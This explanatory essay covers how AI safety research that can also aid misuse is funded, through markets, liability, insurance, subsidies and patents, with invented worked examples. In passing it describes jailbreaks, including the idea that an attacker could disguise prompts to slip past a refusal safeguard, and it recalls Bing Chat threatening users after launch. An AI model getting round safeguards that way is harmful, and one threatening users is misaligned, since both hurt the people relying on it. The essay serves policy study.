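# Patents, public funding and subsidies for AI safety research that can also aid misuse

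## What is being paid for, and why publishing it can do harm

AI safety research is work on making AI systems behave as intended and resist misuse, and it includes finding out how they fail. AI companies, universities, governments and charities pay for it. They mostly get knowledge, such as a training method, a set of test questions or the description of a flaw. Knowledge is easy to copy and useful to people who paid nothing towards it, which is a reason to expect that too little of it will be produced. Some of it is also useful to people who want a model to do harm. Research that can serve both protection and harm is usually called dual-use research.

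Much of the dual-use difficulty comes from how developers protect today's models. They train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and many also filter its inputs and outputs. These measures are called safeguards, and a way of prompting the model that gets past one is called a jailbreak. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, a study from a consortium that builds tests for AI systems, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) point out that jailbreaks work through ordinary language instead of conventional software flaws, and so apply to a broad range of deployed systems. A few paragraphs describing an attack on one model may therefore give someone most of what they need to attack another.

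### Four kinds of result

How much an attacker can learn from published research depends on the kind of result. The first kind is a safeguard that a developer can install, such as a new way of training a model to refuse. The best-known technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. A safeguard benefits the developers who install it, their customers, and the strangers whom a misused model would have hurt. Publishing it also shows attackers how it works, which matters more for some safeguards than for others. In the MLCommons tests, three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbreak prompts than to the same requests made plainly. Maple and colleagues suggest one possible explanation, that a model may refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, whatever it asks for.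 An attacker who knew that a safeguard worked this way would know to make the prompt look less like a jailbreak.

A test of dangerous abilities measures what a model could help somebody do, such as break into a network or make a weapon, or how readily it helps when pushed. Developers can use the results to find problems before release, and customers and regulators can use them to compare products. An attacker can also use them to find the weakest model, and can copy the test items if they are public. The MLCommons team published scores and named the broad families of attack that worked best, such as role-play, but withheld the exact prompts, the reusable templates and the code. It shares the underlying evidence only with authorised auditors and trusted researchers. The team limited access partly to prevent misuse, and partly because developers who saw the attacks could tune their models to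 them, which would spoil the measurement.

A newly found weakness is the most awkward result to handle, because describing it nearly amounts to publishing the attack. The developer of the affected model benefits greatly from hearing first, and other developers benefit because their models may well share the flaw. The common answer is coordinated disclosure, which *AVISE* (2026), a paper presenting tools for testing the security of AI systems, describes as telling the vendor well before publication so that the vendor can fix the flaw. This works only if someone can fix it. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, and its developer cannot fix the copies already downloaded. *AVISE* also argues for publishing attack tools despite the risk, because if researchers stopped, defences would stagnate and only malicious actors would have good tools. This argument relies on a prediction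 that defenders will make better use of published tools than attackers, which could be right for software that vendors patch in a week but wrong for a model that nobody can patch.

Basic theory is a long way from any product. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025), who works for a company that insures AI, gives as examples the study of a neural network's inner workings and proposals for AI systems with mathematically verifiable guarantees. The benefits go to those who later build on the theory, perhaps in products nobody has planned yet, and the theorist's own employer may gain very little. Attackers gain little directly. The worry is more often capability spillover, where safety research also makes AI systems more powerful or speeds their deployment. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, describe a tension between sharing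 safety advances and limiting the spread of abilities with military uses.

In practice the four kinds overlap. A team finds a jailbreak, turns it into a test and trains a safeguard against it. Other researchers can then check the safeguard only if the team tells them a good deal about the jailbreak.

### Why the finder captures only part of the value

Economists classify goods by whether one person's use leaves less for others (rivalry) and whether an owner can keep people out (excludability). An oil reserve is both rival and excludable. Ocean fish are rival but not easily excludable, and a satellite network is excludable but not rival. A stable climate is neither, which makes it a public good.

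Safety research does not fit neatly into one of these categories. Blomquist and colleagues note that the researchers, money and computing power it uses are rival and excludable. The knowledge it produces is non-rival, since eight developers can use the same filter design as easily as one. Whether that knowledge is excludable depends partly on what its owner does. A company can keep a method secret or patent it, though Blomquist and colleagues expect such barriers to be temporary in a field where open preprints have been the norm. But a company cannot limit the benefit of fewer AI-assisted crimes to its paying customers.

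A spillover is a benefit that goes to people who did not pay for the research. The classic account of how spillovers affect private research is Arrow (1962), *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, which treats invention as the production of information. Once a piece of information exists, passing it on costs almost nothing, so society does best if everyone who can use it has it free. But a price of zero gives nobody a reason to produce it. If the inventor charges, some people who would have benefited go without, and the better the inventor is at charging, the more the invention is underused.

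Charging for information is difficult anyway, because a buyer cannot judge what it is worth until the seller reveals it, and by then the buyer has it. Using an invention also reveals part of it, and employees who change jobs take knowledge with them. Arrow imagined someone discovering, after elaborate tests, that a certain metal resists high heat. Everyone who uses the metal for that property should pay, as should the next inventor who is prompted to test related metals and anyone who benefits from what that inventor finds. No workable patent law could trace and charge for all these uses. The same problem arises when a laboratory discovers a new way in which models fail and prompts a dozen others to look for related flaws.

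Arrow then set these practical difficulties aside and showed that the inventor's reward would still be smaller than what the invention could be worth to society. Suppose an invention lowers the cost of making one unit of some product from c to c′, and the inventor can charge a competitive industry any royalty per unit. Firms can keep using the old method, so the royalty cannot exceed c − c′. If the saving is modest, the inventor charges all of it. The price to customers stays at c and the inventor collects the whole benefit, but people who would have bought at c′ but not at c still go without. If the saving is large, the inventor earns more by charging less than c − c′ and selling more. The price then falls, and customers keep part of the gain.

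Arrow concluded that a free-enterprise economy will invest too little in research because research is risky, inventors can capture only some of its value, and it costs the same however many people use the result. He expected the shortfall to be worst for basic research, which is used mainly in other research. *Position* (2025), which argues that governments should make leading AI laboratories release small versions of their models, applies this reasoning directly to AI safety. Trout suspects a shortfall in exploratory safety work for similar reasons. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that many harms from AI fall on third parties, which gives companies less reason to pay to prevent them.

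Measurements of the returns to research as a whole support Arrow's theory. *A Toolkit of Policies to Promote Innovation* (Bloom, Van Reenen and Williams, 2019) cites an estimate, based on three decades of data on American firms, that research and development returned about 60% to society and about 15% to the firm that paid for it. It also cites a study of hybrid corn by the economist Zvi Griliches, who put the return at 700% a year, with almost none going to the seed producers. Griliches warned that he had measured a successful project and left out the failures. Firms can also do too much research. A drug company may spend heavily on a near-copy of a rival's medicine, take the rival's customers and leave patients barely better off. The gap between 60% and 15% is an average across all corporate research, so it supports the theory but doesn't show how large the gap is for AI safety.

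Governments have several ways to narrow the gap. A patent gives an inventor a temporary right to stop others from selling an invention, in return for publishing a description full enough for a skilled reader to make and use it. Push funding, such as a grant or tax credit, pays towards the cost of research before anyone knows the result. Pull funding, such as a prize or bounty, pays only for a result. The US Army Air Corps used this approach before the Second World War. According to a comment by C. J. Hitch printed with Arrow's chapter, aircraft companies built prototypes with their own money, and only the winner got a production contract.

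### An invented example

The following case is invented, with round figures to keep the arithmetic easy. Eight developers sell similar AI models. One of them, the finder, could develop a new safeguard for £2m. The safeguard would be worth £1m to each of the eight, including the finder, and so £8m in total. (This ignores whatever the general public would gain, which would strengthen the case for doing the work.)

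The finder does not do the work, because it would cost £2m and the finder would gain only £1m. Yet the eight together would have been £6m better off if the finder had done it. They could split the cost at £250,000 each, but each would be better off still if the other seven paid.

Now suppose the finder does the work and publishes it, and attackers learn something from it. Call the expected additional harm the misuse cost, M. An attacker who would have worked out the same thing anyway adds nothing to M. If publication creates a one-in-a-hundred chance of an attack that does £200m of damage, M is £2m. Open use by all eight developers is then worth £8m − £2m − M, or £6m − M.

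| Outcome (£m) | Finder | Other seven developers | People whom attackers harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody does the work | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The finder does it and keeps it secret | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| The finder does it and publishes | −1 | +7 | −M | 6 − M |

Research followed by publication is worth paying for if M is below £6m. Once the £2m has been spent, publication brings £7m to the other developers at a cost of M, so it makes sense to publish a finished result whenever M is below £7m. This includes some results that were not worth producing.

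The finder's own column shows −1 whether it publishes the work or keeps it secret, and M does not appear there. This is a simplification, since a real developer would bear part of M, though seldom all of it, if attackers attacked its own product.

### Too little research and too little care

The example contains two separate market failures. Too little research is done, because most of the benefit goes to developers who did not pay for it. Those who publish also take too little care over release, because they do not bear M. A researcher who gains any credit from a publication has a private reason to publish, and that reason is just as strong when M is £10m as when M is close to zero.

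The lack of care over release has been discussed more fully in biology. In 2012 several groups made strains of H5N1 bird flu that could pass through the air between mammals, and a long dispute followed over whether anyone should fund such work. Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie (2017) argue in *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* that people who decide on an activity but do not bear its risks will take more risk than is best for society. Their example is a 2007 outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease at Pirbright in England, which began with badly maintained drainage. Prosecutors could not show that any specific party had been negligent, so the costs stayed with the government, farmers and shoppers. Pirbright was an accident and involved no publication, but Farquhar and colleagues also cite a survey of 127 life-science journals in which none reported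 ever refusing a paper on biosecurity grounds. Perhaps few of the papers were dangerous, but the journals still seem to be a weak check on harmful publication.

*Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) found something similar in AI research. It reviewed 54 papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks, and half of them, 27, came with source code or prompts. Of those 27 papers, 19 acknowledged that the work was dual-use, but only four of the 19 reported a specific countermeasure, such as notifying whoever could fix the flaw, restricting access or giving defenders advice specific to language models. Most of these researchers knew about the risk and released the material anyway. The count does not show how large M was in any of these cases, and in many of them it may have been tiny.

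A policy can fix one failure and worsen the other. If a funder pays the finder's £2m cost and sets no conditions on release, society gains £5m when M is £1m but loses £4m when M is £10m. In the second case, society would have been better off without the funding, because the shortage of research was accidentally protecting the public. A ban on publication removes M, but it also removes the £7m benefit to other developers and leaves the finder with the same £1m loss that stopped it from starting.

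Patents have this imbalance built in. Lee (2022) argues in *Patent Law's Externality Asymmetry* that they let inventors capture much of the benefit their inventions bring to others while largely shielding them from the harms. Lee discusses technologies such as social media filters and predictive policing, which do harm when people use them. An AI safety invention can do harm earlier, when somebody reads its description.

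Few writers have considered the two problems together. Lee found that work on the economics of patents had largely overlooked harms to third parties. Economists of innovation mostly ask how to get more research and count its spread as a benefit, while people who write about disclosure mostly start from a finished result and ask whether to release it. Deciding how to pay for AI safety research requires combining the two literatures, though neither fits the case exactly.

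Farquhar and colleagues come closest to a joint treatment. They propose that funders put a price on a project's risk and add it to the project's cost, so that reviewers compare scientific merit with the full cost to society. In the example, the funder would count the cost as £2m + M and reject the project if M was too high. But M is hard to estimate. When the US government commissioned an independent study of the flu experiments, the analysts quantified the risk of accidents and some risks of deliberate misuse, but not the risk from the information that the research revealed. For most AI safety research, M measures only this last risk.

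## Whether developers would pay for enough safety research on their own

In the invented example, the finder gained too little from its safeguard to bother developing it. Real developers often gain more, and there is a reasonable case that they need no special support, partly because customers want safer products. Trout observes that safety work is hard to separate from work on product quality. Language models sometimes present invented claims as fact, which slows their adoption in fields such as finance, and a company that solved this would gain a large advantage over its rivals. Reinforcement learning from human feedback began as a safety technique and also made models much more helpful.

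Developers also have a financial reason to prevent accidents. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, give the example of Microsoft's Bing Chat, which threatened users soon after its launch and damaged the company's reputation. They expect a reputation for safety to help a company attract customers and staff.

The law could make developers pay for the harms that customers don't notice. A developer that had to pay for all the harm its models did would have reason to keep spending on safety as long as each extra pound prevented at least a pound of harm. If a developer might be unable to pay, the government could make it buy insurance, and the insurer could charge careless developers more. Supporters of this view can add that developers know their own systems better than any grant committee does.

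Companies publish a good deal of safety research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted 255 corporate papers on safety and reliability between January 2020 and March 2025, a fifth of the corporate papers on generative AI in its sample. Universities published 438 such papers, but these made up 14% of their output.

### A model of the market

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, turns part of this argument into economic theory. One provider sells access to a language model, and several competing firms build products on it. Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies that use the model to answer customers. A chatbot might give bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, and the agency then loses reputation or pays a penalty, while the provider does not. More safety training makes such accidents rarer. The participants act in this order:

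1. The provider decides how much safety training to do, which benefits every agency.
2. Each agency bargains separately with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each agency decides how much further safety training to do, which benefits only itself.
4. The agencies compete by choosing how much to sell.

Everyone looks ahead, so Tsoy solves the problem backwards from the last step. An agency's cost for each unit it sells is

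c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here n is the amount of safety data the provider trains on and k is the amount the agency adds. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1, because the provider's general data is less useful for the agency's particular task. The parameter a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the size of the penalty for imperfect training, and β sets how quickly accidents fall as data accumulates.

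An agency keeps adding data until one more data point costs as much as it saves. This gives it a target for the total, k + n^ρ:

k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

λ is the price of a data point, and A is how much the agency's profit rises for each unit by which its costs fall. The agency does only the training still needed to reach the target after the provider has done its part, and none if the provider has gone past the target. Extra effort by the provider therefore replaces effort by the agencies but never lowers the total.

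Competition affects A because an agency with lower accident costs can take customers from its rivals. The agency counts those customers as a gain, but agencies that cared about their joint profit would not, because the rivals lose them. Suppose there are m agencies and γ measures how similar their products are, from 0 to 1. In Tsoy's formulas, A is then (2 + γ(m − 2))/(2 − γ) times its joint-profit value. With eight agencies and γ = 0.5, this factor is about 3.3. If β is 1, each agency then aims for about 1.8 times as much safety as would maximise the industry's profits.

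Adding competitors can still make products less safe, because each agency then has fewer sales and less profit, and so less to gain from lower costs. With the same figures, each of eight agencies aims for about 28% less safety than each of two would.

The industry's profit is also a low standard for public policy. Tsoy's other measure, market welfare, adds the benefit consumers get from the products. The agencies' target exceeds the level of safety that maximizes market welfare only if γ²(m − 1) + γ is greater than 2, which requires at least eight agencies when γ is 0.5. Market welfare still omits the direct harm that accidents do to consumers. When Tsoy adds this harm in an appendix, the best level of safety rises if training can prevent most of the harm. Otherwise it can fall, because safer products sell more and so cause more of the accidents that training cannot prevent.

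The provider may do too little training. In an invented example, extra training would cost it £1m and save each of eight agencies £200,000, or £1.6m in total. If the agencies pay a flat subscription and have the same bargaining power as the provider, the provider collects half the saving, £0.8m. That is less than the training costs, so it does not do the training. The agencies would be willing to pay more as a group, but each negotiates its own fee.

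### Audits, fines and subsidies

Tsoy uses the model to compare four policies.

| Policy | Effect on safety investment | Effect on profits | Cost to the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum standard for the firms' products | Rises if the standard is above the firms' own target | Can rise or fall; firms may stop using AI if the standard is too strict | Administration |
| Audit of the provider's model | Total rises only if the provider must go beyond what it and the firms would have reached anyway | Can rise or fall; the provider may leave if the standard is too strict | Administration |
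| Fines for accidents | Rises | Fall | Enforcement |
| Subsidy for safety training | Rises if it goes to the right recipient | Rise | The subsidy itself |

A moderate audit can be worthwhile even when it leaves total safety unchanged, because one provider then does work that every agency would otherwise repeat. If the agencies are still adding their own training data, subsidizing them raises total safety. If they have stopped, the subsidy should go to the provider, and Tsoy suggests that a tax on the participants could recover part of it. Moving existing liability from the agencies to the provider only makes the provider raise its fee to cover it.

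These results depend on the generous assumptions that enforcement is perfect, the firms are alike, and extra safety training never makes the product less useful. They also assume that access to AI saves each firm only a modest amount, so that no firm drives another out of business. Tsoy's analysis covers only fairly minor errors that become rarer as training data grows, and excludes catastrophes.

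The model leaves out copying, which is its most important omission for research funding. "Safety investment" here means buying more training data, which improves only the buyer's own system or its customers' systems, so nobody discovers a method that a rival can read about and use. Tsoy's argument that adding more providers would make little difference to investment also leaves out copying between them.

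Tsoy's profit formulas can still give a rough idea of what copying would do. Suppose one of the eight agencies discovers a cheaper way to prevent accidents and the other seven adopt it immediately. The discoverer no longer takes customers from them, so its gain drops to the joint-profit value, which is 30% of its gain without copying. It receives one-eighth of the eight agencies' total gain, the same share as the finder in the earlier example. The competitive pressure that makes firms buy private data gives them little reason to produce knowledge that everyone will share.

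### Rare disasters and exploratory research

Trout largely accepts the market argument for frequent, minor accidents and finds little evidence that companies neglect them. Catastrophes are different because they are rare and uncertain, and a company that works to prevent one gains no clear advantage over its competitors. Start-ups have particular reason to put off this work. Many are losing money and need to grow before investors lose patience, so falling behind a rival can seem more dangerous than a lawsuit that may never come.

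As evidence of neglect, Trout cites reports that leading companies rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after release. OpenAI also disbanded its superalignment team, which worked on controlling future systems more capable than people. In a survey of machine-learning researchers, 70% said that safety research should have higher priority. When the survey's examples of safety research included everyday problems such as biased decisions, about the same share wanted higher priority, but fewer chose "much more". Trout infers that catastrophic risks are the most neglected. However, the survey measures opinion, and respondents could easily favor more safety research because they didn't have to say what should get less priority.

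The problem that Arrow described affects exploratory research more, because its results spread easily to other companies. Most of its cost also comes at the start, before the discoverer knows whether a new method works. Refining an established technique is less risky, since the improvement can go into the next product. Trout expects companies to keep doing that, but many experts doubt that refinement will be enough as systems become more capable. Several branches of safety research are also very young, which suggests that much remains to be discovered.

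Trout infers a shortage from these features rather than measuring one. The inference that a shortage exists seems sound, but it does not establish the size, which a funder deciding between £10m and £1bn would need to know.

### What liability and insurance can add

Liability works only if the company can pay. Trout considers a claim of $20bn, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Based on their finances in mid-2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could have paid it, but it would plausibly have bankrupted many start-ups. The largest start-ups have grown strongly since then, so the problem has probably shrunk for them, at least for a $20bn claim. Anthropic's annualised revenue, for example, was only about $2bn in Trout's figures. But Trout based the $20bn on what insurers could cover, and a catastrophe could cost far more.

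Even a developer that can pay for everything has too little incentive to do safety research, because it is liable only for the harm its own models do. If its research also makes seven competitors' models safer, the competitors keep the resulting savings in legal bills. In the earlier example, suppose stricter liability doubled the safeguard's value to each developer, from £1m to £2m. This would help, because the finder would now break even on its £2m cost. But the finder would still receive only an eighth of the benefit, so it would not develop a safeguard that cost £3m, even though the safeguard would be worth £16m to the eight developers together.

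Liability can also discourage companies from looking for problems. Delaney and colleagues discuss research on "model organisms", AI systems that researchers train to misbehave so they can study the behaviour. A company that demonstrates a danger this way may find it harder to claim later that it did not know.

Insurance could deal with the spillovers if each insurer covered enough developers. Suppose the safeguard costs £2m and reduces each of the eight developers' insurance claims by £1m. An insurer that covered all eight would spend £2m and save £8m. If eight insurers covered one developer each, none would pay for the safeguard, because each would have to spend £2m to save £1m, as the finder would. If four insurers covered two developers each, an insurer that paid would break even. Insurers also aren't competing to build the most capable model, so they don't have to choose between safety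 research and research that would help them compete.

Trout therefore wants a legal requirement to insure against AI catastrophes, designed so that one specialist insurer covers the few leading developers. Ideally, this insurer would be a mutual, owned by its policyholders. Trout does not expect such an insurer to appear without the law. The law would also stop developers from meeting the requirement through their own insurance subsidiaries.

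Current policies give insurers little reason to pay for research on catastrophes. The policies probably cover most of the small losses that AI has caused so far, but they almost always exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. An insurer saves nothing by preventing a loss it would not have paid for. Even under Trout's proposal, the insurer would ignore any damage above the limit of its policies. It would also struggle to tell whether its research was working, because most years would pass without a catastrophe anyway. Critics of insurance as a form of regulation point to insurers in other industries that underpriced risks to win business or accepted superficial safety measures from policyholders. Trout, whose employer insures AI, cites these critics and accepts that insurance sometimes makes people less careful.

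The proposal does have an advantage that Trout does not make explicit. If developers were liable when criminals misused their models, their shared insurer would bear part of the misuse cost, M. The insurer would then have reason to fund research and to think carefully about releasing it, and it could send a new safeguard to its policyholders without publishing the details.

### What companies publish

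The best way to check these predictions would be to see what developers work on. Delaney and colleagues tried this for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They looked for papers from January 2022 to July 2024 on the companies' websites and on a large preprint server. On the server, they searched titles for safety terms and kept papers whose first author worked at one of the three companies. They found 80 papers on developing AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale harm, and put each into the best-fitting of 11 categories.

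Of the 80 papers, 69 fell into four categories. Thirty-one were about using human feedback in training, and 19 were about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. Ten were about robustness, meaning reliable behaviour on unusual or hostile inputs, and nine were about testing for dangerous properties.

Delaney and colleagues then considered whether each kind of work would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. They identified three areas that had few papers and where they did not expect companies to gain much more reason to do the work:

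- Model organisms had one paper. The research has little immediate commercial value, and publicity about deliberately misaligned systems could alarm people.
- Multi-agent safety, which deals with harm from interactions between AI systems, had none. When several companies' systems cause an accident together, it may be unclear whom to blame.
- Safety by design had two. It looks for new kinds of AI system that are safer from the start, for instance because someone can prove mathematically how they will behave. Such work may take years to pay off, if it ever does.

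These findings describe mid-2024, and some were incomplete even then. DeepMind had a team working on interactions between AI systems, but the study's search missed its papers, in some cases because their titles lacked the search terms. The study also found no papers on controlling AI systems that might be working against their developers. Its authors knew of only one paper explicitly presented as work on this problem, so the field had barely begun.

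The larger difficulty is that companies do some work they never publish. Research on robustness can show attackers what they need to overcome, so a company may have good reason to keep it private. Other results would help competitors or foreign governments, and sometimes a team doesn't want the trouble of writing a paper. A company that publishes few papers on a subject may therefore be neglecting it, or may be working on it and keeping the results as trade secrets.

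More recent counts are larger but have the same weakness. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found that safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025 at the venues it examined, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of all accepted papers. This growth makes it hard to argue that researchers ignore safety. But a count of papers doesn't show who paid for them, and it gives a small improvement to an old technique the same weight as a major discovery.

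*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* separates companies from universities. Corporate papers were concentrated in testing and alignment (getting models to behave as intended). Companies published little about risks that appear after a model's release and almost nothing about the safety of AI agents, although agents were already becoming popular products. The data end in March 2025, a long time ago for research on agents.

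Spending would be a better guide to effort, but it is harder to measure. Trout cites an estimate that OpenAI spent over $5bn on research and development in 2024, with no separate figure for safety. Delaney and colleagues see no clear boundary between safety research and research that makes models more capable, so any such figure would depend on which work was counted as safety research.

### Which results the market will supply

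Safeguards are the most likely of the four kinds of result to get private money, if they improve the product or prevent a visible embarrassment. The 31 papers on human feedback fit this well. Within that category, Delaney and colleagues expect companies to favour techniques nearly ready for use over speculative ones. Companies have much less commercial reason to fund a safeguard that matters only in a rare disaster or that makes the product noticeably less useful.

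Developers will also produce plenty of tests, because regulators increasingly ask for them and good results help with marketing. But the tests may be poor, since a company has an incentive to write ones that look demanding and are easy to pass. Hiring an outside tester helps, but the tester may go easy on a client to get hired again. Delaney and colleagues therefore see value in independent funding for testing, no matter how much companies spend on it themselves.

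The evidence is most limited for newly found weaknesses. A developer wants to find flaws in its own products before customers or journalists do, and much of this work probably stays inside the company. Developers have less reason to study flaws in a competitor's model or an open-weight one, or to warn others about a shared flaw. They probably give too few of these warnings, even if they do enough to find flaws.

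Companies are least likely to fund basic theory, particularly when it would require them to abandon the methods that currently make them money. Interpretability is a partial exception. It is fairly fundamental, yet the three companies published 19 papers on it, most of them from Anthropic. Delaney and colleagues suggest that companies may be interested because understanding models better could help improve them, but that Anthropic's history and values may explain the interest more than commercial incentives do. If the second explanation is right, the supply of interpretability research depends on the convictions of a few people at one company.

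## The case for patents and other intellectual property

In the invented example, the finder would lose £1m on its safeguard because seven rivals could copy it for free. A patent would let the finder charge them. Supporters like patents because no committee has to decide which research deserves money. The finder funds its own work and earns royalties only if other developers think the safeguard is worth paying for.

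A patent also solves Arrow's problem of selling information that the buyer has not yet seen. The owner can show the method to potential buyers because they still need permission to use it. This matters most to small firms and universities. They often have no AI product of their own, so a safeguard earns them nothing unless they can license it to a company with an AI product.

In return for the patent, the public gets a published description of a safeguard that the inventor might otherwise have kept secret. Other researchers can then read how it works, test it and try to improve it, and anyone can use it free once the patent expires.

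Biotechnology gives this case some support. Calvin and Leung (2020), in *Who owns artificial intelligence?*, describe how American court decisions in the 1990s let companies patent a wider range of biological compounds and processes. Private investment increased, but companies could now claim what had previously counted as basic academic research, and they became more secretive. Calvin and Leung also note that investment in AI grew enormously while nobody was sure which AI inventions were patentable, so the industry as a whole did not need patents to get started. A supporter of patents could answer that those investors expected to sell products, whereas many safeguards mainly protect people other than the buyer and bring in little money.

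### What the finder would earn

Suppose the finder patents the safeguard and charges each of the seven rivals £0.5m. Each rival still gains £0.5m, so all of them have reason to accept. The finder collects £3.5m in royalties and gets £1m of benefit in its own products, which makes £4.5m. After the £2m cost of the research, it is £2.5m better off, and it now does the work. (These figures leave out the cost of obtaining and enforcing the patent.)

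### From application to expiry

Patent law is national, so an inventor needs a separate patent for each country or region. The main steps are similar in most places:

1. **Filing.** The inventor sends the patent office a description of the invention and a set of claims, which define what other people may not do without permission. Researchers have to file early. European law generally refuses a patent on anything that the inventor has already made public, while American law allows a year after the inventor's own publication.
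2. **Security screening.** In the United States and some other countries, officials check whether publication could damage national security. They can impose a secrecy order, which forbids disclosure and withholds the patent.
3. **Publication.** The office normally publishes the application 18 months after the first filing, even if nobody has examined it yet. An applicant who withdraws in time can keep the contents secret.
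4. **Examination.** An examiner decides whether the invention is new, whether it would have been obvious to a specialist, and whether the law allows patents on that kind of thing. This often takes two years or more from filing.
5. **Grant.** The owner can now sue people who use the invention without permission.
6. **Expiry.** The patent normally ends 20 years after filing, or sooner if the owner stops paying renewal fees. Calvin and Leung's figures for 2020 put the American renewal fees at $12,600 over a patent's life for a large company and half that for a small one.

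Lawyers call the required description an enabling disclosure. A skilled reader must be able to follow it without unreasonable experimentation, so the inventor cannot leave out the difficult step. The US Supreme Court confirmed in *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023) that an inventor who claims broader rights must disclose more.

How much an attacker learns from a patent depends on the invention. An applicant patenting a new way of training a model to refuse must explain the training but doesn't have to list the prompts that still get through. If the invention is a tool that generates jailbreaks, the applicant must explain how to generate them.

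In the United States, an applicant who promises not to file in countries that publish at 18 months can ask the patent office to keep the application confidential until grant. If the examiner refuses the patent, the applicant can abandon the application and keep the invention secret. But the applicant gives up protection in most other countries. If three of the seven rivals used the safeguard only outside the United States, the finder would collect £2m in royalties instead of £3.5m. The office also still publishes the description when it grants the patent.

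Even the ordinary 18-month delay before a patent application is published could be useful for a newly found weakness, since developers might fix it before attackers read about it. But patent law doesn't require the applicant to tell developers about the weakness during that time.

### Which results can have a patent

Much safety research is software or mathematics, and patent offices are reluctant to grant patents on either. In *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank* (2014), the US Supreme Court held that running an abstract idea on an ordinary computer does not make it patentable. Calvin and Leung report that in the following years US examiners initially rejected over 90% of AI-related applications, many of them for being abstract ideas. Applicants can reword their claims after a first rejection, so the final rejection rate was probably much lower.

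More recent American decisions have clarified which machine-learning methods can be patented. In *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025), the appeals court for patents rejected claims that merely applied ordinary machine learning to a new kind of data. Later that year, in *Ex parte Desjardins*, a patent office review panel overturned a finding that a method of training a model on new tasks without damaging its earlier skills was an unpatentable abstract idea. A safeguard that changes how a model works therefore has a better chance of being patented than one that uses a standard classifier to look for dangerous requests. European law excludes mathematical methods and computer programs as such, but allows patents on software that solves a technical problem.

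Patents would therefore reward some kinds of safety research much more than others. New safeguards are the most likely to qualify. A system for running tests might also qualify, though a list of test questions would not. Nobody can patent the fact that a model has a weakness, only a method of exploiting or repairing it. Basic theory is mostly unpatentable. This is a drawback because developers already have the most reason to pay for safeguards and the least reason to pay for theory or for warnings to their competitors.

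### Catching rivals who use the invention

A patent earns royalties only if the owner can tell who is using it. Rivals run their filters on their own servers, and a training method may leave no trace that an outsider could recognise in the finished model. Suppose the finder detects each user with probability p and the others pay nothing. Its expected income is then

£1m + (7 × £0.5m × p)

This covers the £2m cost only if p is at least 1/3.5, or about 29%.

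The finder could raise its chances of detecting infringement by writing patent claims about behaviour that outsiders can observe. Developers also describe many of their safeguards in public, and a court can order a company to hand over internal documents once the finder has plausible grounds to sue. American courts may triple the damages for deliberate infringement. If each detected rival had to pay £1.5m, the patent would cover its cost at a detection rate of about 10%.

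But resolving a patent dispute typically costs millions of dollars, according to Scherer (2026) in *Foundational AI patent commons may add fuel to race for market leadership*. A finder owed £0.5m by a single rival would therefore often lose money by suing, and a rival with thousands of patents could sue back. Patents are meant to encourage disclosure, but Calvin and Leung note that a company's published research can serve as evidence of infringement, which gives developers a reason to reveal less about their safeguards.

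Rivals may also avoid paying by changing the method slightly, so the finder cannot charge more than that change would cost them. If a rival could develop an alternative for £0.2m, the seven royalties would come to at most £1.4m. The finder would then need to detect about 71% of users to cover its costs.

### Royalties and the spread of safeguards

Royalties also leave some developers without the safeguard, as Arrow's theory predicts. Suppose two of the seven rivals are small businesses and the safeguard is worth only £0.3m to each. At a royalty of £0.5m, they go without it, and society loses £0.6m of benefit that would have cost almost nothing to provide. People outside these companies also lose protection, and neither the finder nor the rival considers that loss when bargaining. Developers who give away open-weight models may have no revenue to pay a royalty.

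The finder can reduce this problem by charging small developers less. But it might refuse to license the safeguard at all, because having the safest product is an advantage over competitors. A patent even stops a rival from using the same safeguard if the rival later invents it independently. Calvin and Leung describe a legal exception that lets the US government use a patented invention without permission as long as it pays a market rate, but this wouldn't help a commercial developer that wanted to make its chatbot safer.

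According to Calvin and Leung, the European Union protects academic research from infringement claims but the United States does not. An American university that built a patented safeguard to test it could therefore be sued, although suing a laboratory with little money would rarely be worthwhile.

### Patents and misuse

A patent forbids people to use an invention without permission, but anyone may read it. Criminals have little reason to fear an infringement suit. The finder's profit is also the same whatever the misuse cost, M:

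| Outcome (£m) | Finder | Other seven developers | People whom attackers harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody does the work | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patent, all seven pay, M = 1 | +2.5 | +3.5 | −1 | +5 |
| Patent, all seven pay, M = 7 | +2.5 | +3.5 | −7 | −1 |

The patent works as its supporters promise when M is £1m, but when M is £7m it leads the finder to do work that leaves society £1m worse off than if nobody had started it.

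Ordinary examination does not catch this, because the examiner never estimates M. European law bars patents on inventions whose commercial use would offend morality or public order, but the bar is unlikely to apply to a safeguard, which has an obvious legitimate use. The office may also have published the application before an examiner considers the question. Security screeners check applications early enough, but they look for threats to national security and would probably let through a description that helped ordinary fraudsters.

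Patents may still be less useful to attackers than this suggests. Their language is dense, they appear at least a year after most researchers would have posted a paper, and many jailbreaks stop working in that time. So M might be small for a safeguard on a hosted model that its developer updates every few months. The delay protects open-weight models much less, because old copies stay in use.

### How AI companies use their patents

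Large technology companies collect AI patents mainly to protect themselves from one another's lawsuits. A company that can sue back is less likely to be sued, and Calvin and Leung quote a Google lawyer who compared the arrangement to mutually assured destruction. This defensive use brings in no royalties, so it does not pay anyone for safety research.

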